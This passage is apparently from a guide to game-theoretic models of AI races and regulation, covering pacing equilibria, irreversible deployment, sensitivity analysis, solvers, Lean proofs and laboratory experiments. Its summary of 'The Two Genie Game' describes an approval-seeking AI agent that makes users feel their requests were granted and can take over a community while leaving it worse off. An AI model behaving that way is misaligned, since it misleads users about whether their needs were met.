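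Fudenberg and Koh put an upper bound on the chance of disaster in any subgame-perfect equilibrium by working out the lowest payoff a firm can guarantee itself. A firm can always race, or it can pause and let its rival lead, since the rival would also lose its profits in a disaster and so has its own reasons for caution. Raising one firm's guaranteed payoff raises the other's, and repeating this argument gives a minimum payoff for both. An equilibrium with too high a chance of disaster would give the firms less than this minimum, so the minimum limits how likely disaster can be by any date.

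The ceiling applies only if the firms start level at the threshold, *r* is greater than *α*, and *g* is greater than ½. The worked example does not meet the last two conditions, so its only limit is the risk from racing the whole time. With a hazard of 0.05, that risk is a 39 per cent chance of disaster within ten years.

### Progress that rivals can't see

Firms use new models internally before they release them. In another version of the game, a model becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only after a lag of *L* years. A firm that secretly races gains a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival can react. With a constant hazard, this is worth

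(1 − e^(−*aL*))/*a* + e^(−*aL*)/*b*

where *a* = *r* − *α* + *βg* + *λ* and *b* = *r* − *α* + *β* + *λ*. Between the two cutoffs, pacing can last only if this is no more than the value of joint pacing.

In the worked example, pacing can survive a lag of up to 14 years at a hazard of 0.05, but only 2.5 years at 0.035 and about six months at 0.031. Secrecy therefore matters most when the firms barely prefer pacing. Pacing can survive any lag if the hazard is above the upper cutoff, but no amount of openness can sustain it below the lower one. In a faster industry, where every rate in the example was ten times higher, the tolerable lags would be a tenth as long.

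Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from letting outside evaluators follow their internal progress. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that openness makes a race between close rivals more dangerous, but the states in their model choose a safety level only once. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can respond to what it sees, and the prospect of that response discourages cheating.

### The calls to pace in 2026

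*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that in January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. He replied, "I think so". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. A month later, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if its safety measures fell behind. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as saying that restraint by one company "wouldn't actually help anyone" if its rivals carried on.

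In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They said that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research.

Amodei (2026) followed in September with a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Companies would first give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that other major developers backed the appeal.

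These statements fit the middle range of hazards best. If the hazard were below the lower cutoff, the companies would prefer a joint race to a joint slowdown. If it were above the upper cutoff, a company with a clear lead would slow down whatever its rivals did. But a company might also call for pacing because it expects the rules to burden its competitors more, or because it cares about harms other than its own lost profits, which the model leaves out. The statements are therefore weak evidence of how large the companies think the hazard is.

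Amodei (2026) went further in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which rejected a complete pause but proposed legislation that included a speed limit. Under this limit, a company couldn't use a much more capable new model to improve later ones for an initial 60 to 90 days. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic will try a 14-day wait by itself. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has also delayed its next model by six weeks.

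The worked example gives one reason for a leader to take such a step. At a hazard of 0.05, a leader that slows for a year loses about 0.1 if its rival keeps racing and gains about 2.8 if its rival then paces. It should therefore slow if it thinks there is even a 4 per cent chance that the rival will pace. This reasoning doesn't apply to a firm without a lead. If it slowed to half speed for a year while its rival raced, its later profits would be about 6 per cent lower and the world would be no safer.

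Anthropic's steps are small, however. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that a 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone it by about two months, and the six-week delay would postpone it by only two or three days. These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty.

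Lifland also argues that a domestic slowdown alone can't reduce the risk enough, because safety research needs many years, far longer than the American lead over China. In the game, American companies would slow down while a rival caught up, without that rival having agreed to pace its own development afterwards. China's reaction isn't promising. According to the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, China has called the appeals a "Cold War tactic".

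### When stopping is irreversible

Firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can always speed up again. In *Racing to Ruin*, each firm develops at full speed until it stops for good, perhaps because it has disbanded its teams. The hazard comes from developing the technology, so it disappears once both firms have stopped.

If firms see each other's decisions immediately, backward induction limits the race. Eventually the hazard exceeds the rate at which a firm's profit would grow if it continued while its rival stood still. From then on, if one firm stopped, the other would stop too. Both firms know this, so neither continues past that point. Even a limited race can still be very dangerous. For example, if a firm's own progress raises its profits by 12 per cent a year and the hazard starts at zero and rises by 0.02 a year, both firms stop after six years, by which time the chance that a disaster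 has already happened is 30 per cent.

Even this limit disappears when firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. A firm that stops may then lose ground for a long time before its rival notices, so racing forever can be an equilibrium, and disaster is then certain. With fast enough monitoring, every equilibrium ends in a stop. But faster monitoring also tempts each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. If each firm thinks it likely enough that its rival will never stop, both race until disaster in every equilibrium.

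### When release is irreversible

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers an irreversible release. Two players compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive tasks. The first to deploy pays a cost *I* and ends the game. With probability *π* the system is safe and worth *V*, of which the other player gets a share *S*. Otherwise a catastrophe costs each of them *D*:

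leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever *V* exceeds *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*π*), however large *D* is. But the leader expects to gain from deploying only if *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/((1 − *S*)*π*). Tan calls the range between these values the suicide region, where players deploy at an expected loss.

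Suppose *π* is 0.8, *I* is 10, *D* is 200 and the winner takes everything. The suicide region then covers values of *V* from 12.5 to 62.5. At a *V* of 40, the leader expects −18 and the follower −40, although both would get 0 if nobody deployed. A larger *D* widens the region by raising its upper end. More deployments then have a negative expected value, although players don't deploy any sooner.

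Tan treats the rival's deployment as the default. If each player could trust the other never to deploy, neither would give up a payoff of 0 for −18, and waiting would be an equilibrium too. That trust is hard to maintain if *V* keeps rising. Once *V* passes 62.5, the leader does better by deploying than by waiting, so each player expects the other to deploy then and wants to act just before. The other player can foresee this, and cooperation unravels back to *V* = 12.5, much as it does from a known last round.

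The pressure to deploy is greater if each player thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. A player that puts its own chance of safety at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.7 expects an extra benefit of 0.1 × 200 = 20 from going first. This outweighs the loss of 10, so it would deploy even if AGI were worth nothing to it.

One of Tan's remedies is to require the leader to deposit money, which it forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate. Tan calculates that a deposit of 2*D*, or 400 in the example, would delay deployment until deploying benefits the two players together. But this calculation assumes that the leader loses the deposit only if the system turns out to be unsafe. If the leader always loses it for deploying without a certificate, as Tan's description says, a deposit of 2(1 − *π*)*D*, or 80, is enough. Even that could be impossibly large when *D* is the cost of a global catastrophe.

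The other remedy is to share the prize. In the example, the follower would need about 44 per cent of it. A treaty could set this share in advance, though a winner with overwhelming power might refuse to hand it over.

Qi studies two firms releasing ordinary AI models. The first to release gets the larger market share, so both release too early. Qi concludes that a compulsory wait between finishing a model and releasing it would lead firms to finish sooner and release poorer models. Qi's payoffs don't seem to support this. An equal wait for both firms lowers the value of leading and following by the same proportion, so it gives neither a reason to finish earlier. A minimum quality standard, which Qi prefers, is still better targeted, since it makes firms improve the model before release.

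### Why the models disagree

| Model | What is irreversible | Can one player reduce the danger by holding back? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | only disaster | yes, if it is ahead | racing, pacing or either, depending on the hazard |
| *Racing to Ruin* | stopping | only if the other then stops | a limited race if news is fast, possibly an endless one if it is slow |
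| *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* | deployment | no | deployment at an expected loss |

A higher risk encourages restraint in the two models by Fudenberg and Koh because a player can make itself safer by holding back, either directly or by persuading its rival to hold back too. In Tan's model the rival deploys an equally dangerous system anyway, so holding back does not make a player safer. Winning also matters more in Tan's model because the follower gets nothing and never has another turn, whereas in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* a firm that falls behind still earns profits and can catch up.

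Gradual improvements to commercial models look more like the first case, since companies release new versions every few months and copy each other's advances. Tan's assumptions fit better if one system could give its owner lasting control, or if a developer published the weights of a dangerous model. The same industry could move from one situation to the other as its models improve.

### Advice when there are several equilibria

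If racing and pacing are both equilibria, predicting one of them requires an assumption about what the players expect. The modeller should report both equilibria, along with how confident a player must be in its rival's restraint before it slows down. In the worked example, the required confidence was 4 per cent for a leader half a year ahead.

In this middle range, a government may be able to move firms from racing to pacing without changing their payoffs much. Public commitments and outside evaluators can be enough if they convince each firm that the other will pace. Below the lower cutoff, these measures would achieve little, because each firm would rather race even if it were sure the other would pace. The government would then have to change the payoffs, for example with penalties for racing or liability for harm to the public.

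Nobody knows the real hazard well enough to say which case applies, so measures that help in several models are the best place to start. Monitoring is one such measure, because it makes cheating on a pacing agreement less attractive and because Tan's deposit can't work without inspectors who can certify a system. However, Tan warns that monitoring could also lead a player to release an unsafe system when it sees that its rival is about to deploy. An agreement to share the prize would reduce that temptation, and the players are more likely to accept one while neither knows who will win.

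## Checking whether the answer survives changed assumptions

Most numbers in a game tree are rough estimates, so the modeller needs to know how wrong each could be before the answer changes. In a sensitivity analysis, the modeller first finds the flip points, the values at which some player would change its choice, and then varies the inputs one at a time and together. Finally, the modeller changes the structure of the game by adding an option, reordering the moves or using another solution concept.

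British officials do something similar when they appraise public spending, and they call a flip point a switching value. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance examples of appraisal calculations* has separate chapters of worked examples on sensitivity analysis and switching values. Designing Buildings' *Switching value* quotes the 2018 definition as the value of a key input at which officials would recommend a different option or refuse the funding. In a game, other players also respond when an input changes, so the result can change abruptly.

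### Flip points of the testing-rule game

In the base solution of the testing-rule game, the developer ignores the rule because the regulator would tolerate a breach. Let *p* be the chance that an untested model causes a serious accident, 0.10 in the example. The regulator values tolerating a breach at 6 − 50*p* and withdrawal at −1, so it tolerates breaches if *p* is below 0.14. If the regulator would tolerate a breach, the developer values an untested release at 10 − 20*p* and testing at 6.6, so it prefers to skip the test if *p* is below 0.17.

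| Chance of an accident without testing | Regulator's response to a breach | Developer under a rule | Developer without a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.14 | tolerates | skips the test | skips the test |
| 0.14 to 0.17 | withdraws the model | tests | skips the test |
| above 0.17 | withdraws the model | tests | tests |

The rule changes behaviour only in the middle row. If every value of *p* from 0 to 0.30 is equally likely, that happens in 10 per cent of cases. This figure depends on the range of *p* as well as the game. If experts could narrow the range to between 0.05 and 0.20, the figure would be 20 per cent.

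The regulator can be better off with a more dangerous technology. When *p* rises from 0.139 to 0.141, the threat of withdrawal becomes credible, so the developer runs the test it would otherwise skip, and the regulator's payoff rises from −0.95 to 4. A modeller who tried only 0.10 and 0.20 would see the developer start testing but would miss the range in which it tests because of the rule.

The other inputs have flip points too. In this table, each input changes while the rest keep their original values:

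| Input | Original value | Flip point | Change needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the regulator gives up by withdrawing a model that would have caused no accident | 7 | 5 | −29% | the threat becomes credible |
| Chance of an accident without testing | 0.10 | 0.14 | +40% | the threat becomes credible |
| Cost of an accident to society, as the regulator counts it | 50 | 70 | +40% | the threat becomes credible |
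| Revenue the developer loses by testing | 3 | 1.6 | −47% | the developer tests unprompted |
| Developer's loss from an accident | 20 | 37.5 | +88% | the developer tests unprompted |
| Chance of an accident after testing | 0.02 | none | none | no change |

The last row can help a regulator decide what to pay for. Even a perfect test would leave the developer with 7, compared with 8 from skipping it. So more accurate tests wouldn't change the developer's choice, but cheaper or faster ones could.

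The table gives differences in payoff between outcomes, because a percentage change in a single payoff is meaningless when the scale's zero is arbitrary.

### Changing several inputs together

Changing the inputs one at a time can make an answer look more robust than it is. The regulator still tolerates a breach if only the chance of an accident rises by 20 per cent, to 0.12, or only its cost does, to 60. But if both rise, the expected cost is 0.12 × 60 = 7.2, which is more than the 7 the regulator gives up by withdrawing the model. The threat to withdraw it is then credible, and the rule works.

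With *D* as the cost of an accident to society, *L* as the developer's loss from one and *k* as the revenue it loses by testing, the rule changes behaviour when *p* is between

7/*D* and 0.02 + *k*/*L*

With the original values, this gives 0.14 and 0.17. If *D* were equally likely to take any value from 50 to 100, independently of *p*, the rule would matter in about 24 per cent of cases instead of 10 per cent. But if *k* were 1.6, *D* would have to exceed 70 for the rule to matter at all, because the developer would otherwise start testing before the threat became credible.

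Real inputs may also be related. A more capable model might be both more dangerous and more profitable to release early, so a modeller who varied *p* and *k* independently would test many unlikely combinations.

### Changing the structure

Suppose the regulator can also respond to a breach with a fine that costs the developer 2 and gains the regulator 0.1. The rule then works whenever *p* is between 0.07 and 0.17, which is a third of the range from 0 to 0.30. Adding this option changes the result more than most plausible corrections to the numbers would.

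Adding an option can also leave the prediction unchanged but make the recommendation wrong. Suppose the developer can release its model only abroad, which is worth 7 to the developer and −1 to the regulator. In the original game the developer doesn't use this option, because an untested release at home is worth 8. But if a law makes withdrawal automatic, the developer releases abroad, because testing is worth only 6.6. The regulator would then be better off without the law. Modellers therefore need to repeat the checks on the game that would result from following their advice.

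The order of moves also matters. If the law fixes the regulator's response before the developer chooses, and the developer has no foreign option, the rule makes the developer test at any *p* below 0.17. The regulator prefers testing to an untested release once *p* is above 0.04, so a rule with automatic withdrawal helps between these two values, which is 43 per cent of the range. Such a rule is therefore a more robust recommendation than the rule alone.

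However, the developer must be able to see the commitment. The catalogue of games in The Gambit Project's *Gambit Documentation* (2026) includes an example of this problem from a 1995 paper by the economist Kyle Bagwell. Suppose committing lowers the regulator's payoff by 0.1 and the developer's information about the commitment is wrong 1 per cent of the time. A developer that is sure the regulator has committed will treat any sign to the contrary as an error, and test. The regulator could then gain 0.1 by not committing. The only equilibrium without random choices is therefore one in which the regulator doesn't commit and the developer doesn't test.

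Changing the solution concept can reverse the answer too. Of the five Nash equilibria in the game's payoff table, two have the developer testing under a rule, but neither is subgame-perfect. Another concept, quantal response equilibrium, lets players make mistakes, and makes costly mistakes rarer than cheap ones. In its usual form, a player chooses the better of two options with probability

1/(1 + e^(−*λ*Δ))

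where Δ is the difference in expected payoff and *λ* measures how precisely the player chooses. With *λ* at 1, the regulator mistakenly withdraws an untested model 12 per cent of the time, because withdrawal is worse by 2. This reduces the developer's payoff from skipping the test to about 6.8, barely more than the 6.6 from testing. The developer then tests 45 per cent of the time under the rule and 20 per cent without it. A rule that perfectly rational players would ignore therefore has a considerable effect on players who make mistakes. The value of *λ* has to come from evidence about behaviour.

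*Robust equilibria in continuous games* (2025) calls an equilibrium strategically robust if it remains an equilibrium after any sufficiently small change in the payoffs. In the base solution, the regulator's decision to announce a rule isn't robust by this standard, because its two options have equal payoffs. Its decision to tolerate a breach is more secure, with a margin of 2, as is the developer's decision to skip the test, with a margin of 1.4.

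### A fine that deters cheating without deterring members

A small model posted on an online forum in August 2026 shows how the same checks work for an international AI agreement. A developer can join and obey the rules, join and secretly break them, or stay out. Its payoffs are

obey: *V* − *C* − *hF*

cheat: *V* + *G* − *H* − *dF*

stay out: 0

*V* is the value of membership, *C* the cost of obeying, *G* the extra gain from cheating and *H* the cost of hiding it. *F* is the fine, or an equivalent loss such as a withdrawn licence. A member who cheats incurs this loss with probability *d*, and an honest member wrongly incurs it with probability *h*.

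Obeying is better than cheating if *F* is above (*G* + *C* − *H*)/(*d* − *h*), provided that cheats are more likely to be fined than honest members. Obeying is better than staying out if *F* is below (*V* − *C*)/*h*. The fine has to fall between these limits. A higher fine deters more cheating, but honest members also lose more when they are fined by mistake.

The example sets *V* at 0.48, *C* at 0.20, *G* at 0.35, *H* at 0.10, *d* at 0.50 and *h* at 0.06. The lower limit on the fine is then 0.45/0.44, or 1.02, and the upper limit is 0.28/0.06, or 4.67. Even the lowest effective fine is more than twice the value of membership, so expelling cheats wouldn't be enough to deter them.

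With a fine of 1.46, obeying beats both alternatives by 0.192. The forum post then changes each input by 50 per cent. The value of membership is 0.80 times the share of frontier AI capacity that the agreement covers, which is 60 per cent here.

| Input | Obeying minus cheating, input −50% | Same, input +50% | Obeying minus staying out, input −50% | Same, input +50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from cheating | 0.367 | 0.017 | 0.192 | 0.192 |
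| Cost of obeying | 0.292 | 0.092 | 0.292 | 0.092 |
| Cost of hiding | 0.142 | 0.242 | 0.192 | 0.192 |
| Fine | −0.129 | 0.514 | 0.236 | 0.149 |
| Chance of fining a cheat | −0.173 | 0.557 | 0.192 | 0.192 |
| Chance of a mistaken fine | 0.236 | 0.149 | 0.236 | 0.149 |
| Value at full coverage | 0.192 | 0.192 | −0.048 | 0.432 |
| Coverage | 0.192 | 0.192 | −0.048 | 0.432 |

A negative number means that the agreement fails. Developers cheat if the fine or the chance of catching them halves, and stay out if coverage or the value of membership halves. The agreement still holds if any one value rises by 50 per cent. But if the gain from cheating and the cost of obeying both rise by that much, cheating becomes the better choice by 0.083.

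The author says they have no formal training in game theory or computer science, and used AI to check the reasoning. This matters little here because the algebra is correct and anyone can check it by hand. But the values are only illustrative, and the structure leaves out two important responses.

The model has a single developer and fixes everyone else's behaviour, including coverage. Honest membership is worthwhile only if coverage exceeds 36 per cent, so if many small developers choose at the same time, there are two equilibria, one in which they all join and one in which none do. The model also fixes the chance of catching a cheat. In Tsebelis's inspection game, doubling the fine halves inspections. If that halved the chances of both correct and mistaken fines, doubling the fine would not change any margin in this model.

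### What solvers establish

Software can repeat these checks much faster than a person can. The free program Gambit can build and solve finite games in tree or table form.

Gambit's guarantees depend on the method used. For two-player games, it can give equilibrium probabilities as exact fractions. In a card game from its manual, Alice sees whether she has a king or a queen and Bob doesn't. Gambit finds that she always bets with a king and bluffs with a queen one time in three, while Bob calls two bets in three. Other methods stop at an approximate equilibrium, where no player could gain more than a tiny amount by changing strategy. According to the manual, one method is "not guaranteed to find all, or even any" equilibria. So if a solver returns one equilibrium, the modeller can't assume it is the only one.

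The user also chooses the solution concept. In an example from Selten's 1975 paper, the Gambit Project's *gambit-enumpure* finds one equilibrium without random choices. It finds three if it is set to check only changes at a single information set, because it then ignores gains a player could make by changing two choices together. The program doesn't determine which list is the better prediction.

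Extra players and hidden information make games much harder to solve. Ganzfried (2025), in *Quadratic Programming Approach for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, tested Gambit on a three-player poker game with four cards and one round of betting. Even after he removed the obviously bad moves, only one of Gambit's methods solved the game, and it took over 40 seconds to find an approximate answer. His own method took under 2.5 seconds. A game between a regulator and two labs with private information could easily be larger.

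For one class of finite games with chance events, *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems* (2025) finds that it is easier to check whether a proposed solution is a subgame-perfect equilibrium than whether it is a Nash equilibrium. Subgame perfection is the stricter requirement, but it lets a computer check different parts of the game separately.

### What computer-checked proofs establish

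A proof in a language such as Lean offers more assurance than a solver's result, because a computer checks that every step follows from the definitions and assumptions. *Formalizing Scarf, Brouwer, and Nash in Lean* (2026) proves Nash's theorem on the existence of equilibria and lists game trees and stricter equilibrium concepts as future work.

Ramos and Soria (2026), in *From Rules to Nash Equilibria*, used Lean to analyse which decks of Pokémon cards players should bring to a tournament. They took the win rates of 14 types of deck against each other from real tournaments and verified an equilibrium that uses only some of them. They then recalculated the equilibrium 10,000 times with win rates drawn from the range of statistical uncertainty. Only 2.1 per cent of the runs produced exactly the same set of decks. The broader conclusions held up better. Three decks each appeared in more than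 96 per cent of the equilibria, and the most popular deck in real tournaments was absent from 78 per cent. Verifying the original calculation in Lean couldn't correct for sampling error or biased reporting in the data.

Readers of an AI governance model need to know which results a computer has proved and which are assumed. *The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) makes this unusually clear. In the model, users choose between two AI agents. The first tries to make users feel that it has granted their requests, while the second audits each request for harm and may modify or refuse it. Under certain conditions, once a critical share of users has chosen the second agent, the rest will very probably follow.

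Lean proves some results outright, including a formula that compares each agent's chance of taking over the community from a single user. Other results depend on three hypotheses that Lewis-Sandy lists:

- The audited agent's disadvantage when few people use it must be no larger than its advantage when correspondingly many do. For example, if it is less attractive by 0.2 when 30 per cent of people use it, it must be more attractive by at least 0.2 when 70 per cent do.
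- The difference in attractiveness must change smoothly enough with the number of users, and must cross zero cleanly at the critical share.
- One factor in an estimate of the waiting time takes its standard form. The main results don't use it.

The model also relies on nine stated assumptions. Among them are that users can tell in hindsight when an agent didn't really grant a request, that they tell each other, and that the community never forgets a harm. The first is doubtful for harms that are subtle or slow. If users never noticed such harms, the approval-seeking agent would keep its advantage.

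Another assumption is that the audit gives weight to the harms the community cares about. Lewis-Sandy shows that if the audit neglects some kind of harm, an agent that is useful enough to individuals can still take over while leaving the community worse off. The mathematics of adoption is the same as when the assumption holds, and nothing in the model then reverses the change.

Checking the mathematics by computer would probably have caught errors such as Aarne and Petrie's mistaken threshold and the misplaced floor in the printed backfiring theorem. But Aarne and Petrie couldn't have used a proof checker such as Lean to find out how much a state values winning the race.

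## Testing the predictions against people, AI agents and events

A computer can prove that a prediction follows from a tree's assumptions, but testing whether the prediction is true requires evidence about behaviour. The testing-rule game predicts that the developer will skip the test. If real developers tested anyway, it might be because they fear accidents more than the modeller assumed, expect the regulator to withdraw untested models even against its own interest, or don't think that far ahead. The modeller would have to change a different part of the tree in each case.

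Laboratory experiments help to separate these explanations because the experimenter sets the payoffs in money and explains the rules to everyone. A forecast of a real event tests the whole tree at once, including the choice of players and payoffs. If it fails, the modeller still has to work out which assumption was wrong, and even a flawed tree can produce a correct forecast by luck.

### Backward induction in the laboratory

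Experimenters often test backward induction with the centipede game. Two players take turns. The player on move can take the larger share of a sum of money, which ends the game, or pass, which makes the sum grow. Engineering & Science's *Do Unto Others Before They Do Unto You* (1994) gives the payoffs for a version with four moves:

| Where the game ends | First player gets | Second player gets |
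|---|---|---|
| First player takes at move 1 | $0.40 | $0.10 |
| Second player takes at move 2 | $0.20 | $0.80 |
| First player takes at move 3 | $1.60 | $0.40 |
| Second player takes at move 4 | $0.80 | $3.20 |
| Nobody takes | $6.40 | $1.60 |

At move 4, the second player gets $3.20 by taking and $1.60 by passing, so they take. The first player foresees this and takes at move 3. The same reasoning leads back to move 1, where the first player takes $0.40, although both players would earn far more if neither ever took.

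*An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1992) found that people don't play this way. According to EconPort's *The Centipede Game*, the first player took the money at once in only 7 per cent of the four-move games, 1 per cent of the six-move games and 15 per cent of the games with higher stakes. Of the 138 participants, one took the money at every opportunity and nine always passed. People learned to take it sooner as they played more games. A replication, *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment* (2015), found somewhat faster unravelling over ten rounds.

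These participants were students, who may not be used to thinking several moves ahead. Two teams tested chess players, who are used to it, and got opposite results. In *Field Centipedes*, Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009) found that most players took the money immediately. In *Checkmate*, Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009) followed the same design as closely as they could at two American tournaments, and almost no players took the money immediately.

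| | Palacios-Huerta and Volij | Levitt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chess players who took at move 1 | 69% | 3.9% |
| Grandmasters who took at move 1 | 26 of 26 | 0 of 16 |

Levitt and colleagues also had their players play a game that tests backward reasoning more directly. Two players take turns to add a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches exactly 100 wins $10. A player who brings the total to 90 can always win, because the opponent must then leave it between 91 and 99. The same is true of 80, 70 and so on down to 10, so the second player can always win. Of the 103 pairs, 57 per cent found this solution at the first opportunity. When players could add any number from 1 to 10, the winning totals became 1, 12, 23 and so on up to 89, and only 13 per cent found the solution at the first opportunity.

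Fifteen players made no mistakes in either version. Ten of them moved first in the centipede game, and all ten passed. They could evidently reason backward, so they must have passed for another reason. Money was a good one, since first players who passed at move 1 earned $44.85 on average, while taking would have earned them $4. But selfishness can't explain every pass, because 37 per cent of the players who reached the last move passed there too, even though doing so was certain to lose them $64.

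Nobody has fully explained why the two groups of chess players behaved so differently. They may have expected different behaviour from their opponents. In a separate laboratory experiment, Palacios-Huerta and Volij found that students reached the backward-induction outcome ten times as often when they played chess players as when they played other students. Levitt and colleagues point out that tournament players often agree to share prizes, which may have made their participants more trusting.

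People can also respond to outcomes that backward induction treats as irrelevant. *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour* (Saponara, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) compared two six-move centipede games. If neither player took the money, both got nothing in one game and half each in the other. A selfish player should take at move 1 in both games, but the fair ending made people about 24 percentage points more likely to pass all the way to the end.

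The testing-rule game requires much less foresight than these experiments. The developer has to predict only one choice by the regulator, and the regulator's last choice requires no prediction. The race with a known end after ten years depends on a much longer chain of reasoning. The centipede results suggest that two labs in such a race might keep to a pacing agreement for several years before one broke it, so an expiry date may weaken the agreement less than the theory implies. However, labs may be less trusting than the students in the experiments because billions of dollars would be at stake instead of a few.

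### Mistakes that depend on their cost

McKelvey and Palfrey first explained their results by altruism. If a few players like to be generous, selfish ones have a reason to pass early, hoping that their opponent is generous or will think they are. A second experiment, in which the total stayed the same and each pass made the shares more unequal, undermined this explanation. Even generous players had no reason to pass, since the most equal division was available at move 1, yet more than half of the games continued past that move.

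An alternative is quantal response equilibrium, the concept from the sensitivity analysis that makes costly mistakes rarer than cheap ones. In a game tree, each player also takes into account the mistakes that others will make later. Here are the results for the four-move centipede game, using the same logistic formula with *λ*, the precision of the players' choices, at 2 per dollar:

| Move | Value of taking | Expected value of passing | Chance of taking |
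|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.40 | $0.99 | 24% |
| 2 | $0.80 | $1.05 | 38% |
| 3 | $1.60 | $1.02 | 76% |
| 4 | $3.20 | $1.60 | 96% |

Passing at move 4 costs the second player $1.60, so it happens only 4 per cent of the time. Passing at move 3 costs the first player 58 cents and happens 24 per cent of the time. That is often enough to make passing at move 2 worth more than taking, and passing at move 1 is better still. A small chance of mistakes at the end therefore makes passing at the start sensible, even if everyone is selfish.

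The calculation reproduces the general pattern, in which people become more likely to take as the game goes on. But participants took at move 1 in only 7 per cent of games, while the calculated figure never falls below about 23 per cent, whatever the value of *λ*. McKelvey and Palfrey (1998), in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games*, fitted their model to the original data and concluded that it could account for behaviour they had earlier attributed to altruism. Generosity may still play a part.

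In the testing-rule game, the prediction that developers test 45 per cent of the time under a rule is only as reliable as the value of *λ* used, which was 1. A modeller who fits *λ* to past behaviour needs to check it against other cases, because a model with adjustable errors can fit many patterns that have already been observed.

### People in an AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested behaviour in a game about AI itself. They recruited participants online and paired them as competing companies. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development without seeing the other's current choice. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earned more in the round:

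| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything they had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. For example, with a maximum of 60 per cent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything.

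The expected payoffs for a race of nine rounds, the average length, show what was at stake:

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Unsafe against a Safe rival | Unsafe once against a Safe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 109.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 103.0 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 99.4 |

At the two higher risk levels, both players would do much better if both stayed safe. But a player can beat a rival who is always safe by playing Unsafe in just one round, which involves little risk.

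Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses: that people would choose Unsafe less often at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60, and that people's willingness to gamble would affect how often they chose it. But participants chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time at both levels, and their choices in a separate gambling task didn't predict their behaviour in the race. One possible reason for the first result, based on the payoff table, is that raising the maximum from 60 to 90 per cent reduces the value of a single Unsafe round against a safe rival only from 103 to 99.

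The researchers added the 10 per cent version after seeing that people weren't behaving as their original model predicted. Participants in that version chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time, significantly more than in the other versions. However, they took part months later, and 69 per cent of them were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent version. The difference is no longer significant in regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

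The other findings come from exploratory analyses of 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest is that people tended to follow their rivals. Among those who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. But in the preregistered type of regression, which allows for some pairs choosing Unsafe more often than others overall, the figure falls to about 1.3 and is just short of statistical significance at the usual threshold.

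The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result is barely significant, and only if the analysis includes what people did in the first round. After a round in which the player had chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, and people who were further ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again. Choosing Unsafe also puts a player ahead, which could hide a real effect of falling behind. A better test would randomly give some players a head start.

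Another limit of the experiment is that only the winner bears the risk, whereas in most of the race models above a catastrophe harms both sides. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would be more careful if their rival's unsafe AI could hurt them too. It does give modellers a reason to include states in which players know their rival's last move, and to be cautious about assuming that people respond to a higher risk simply because it lowers their expected payoff.

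### The same race with AI agents

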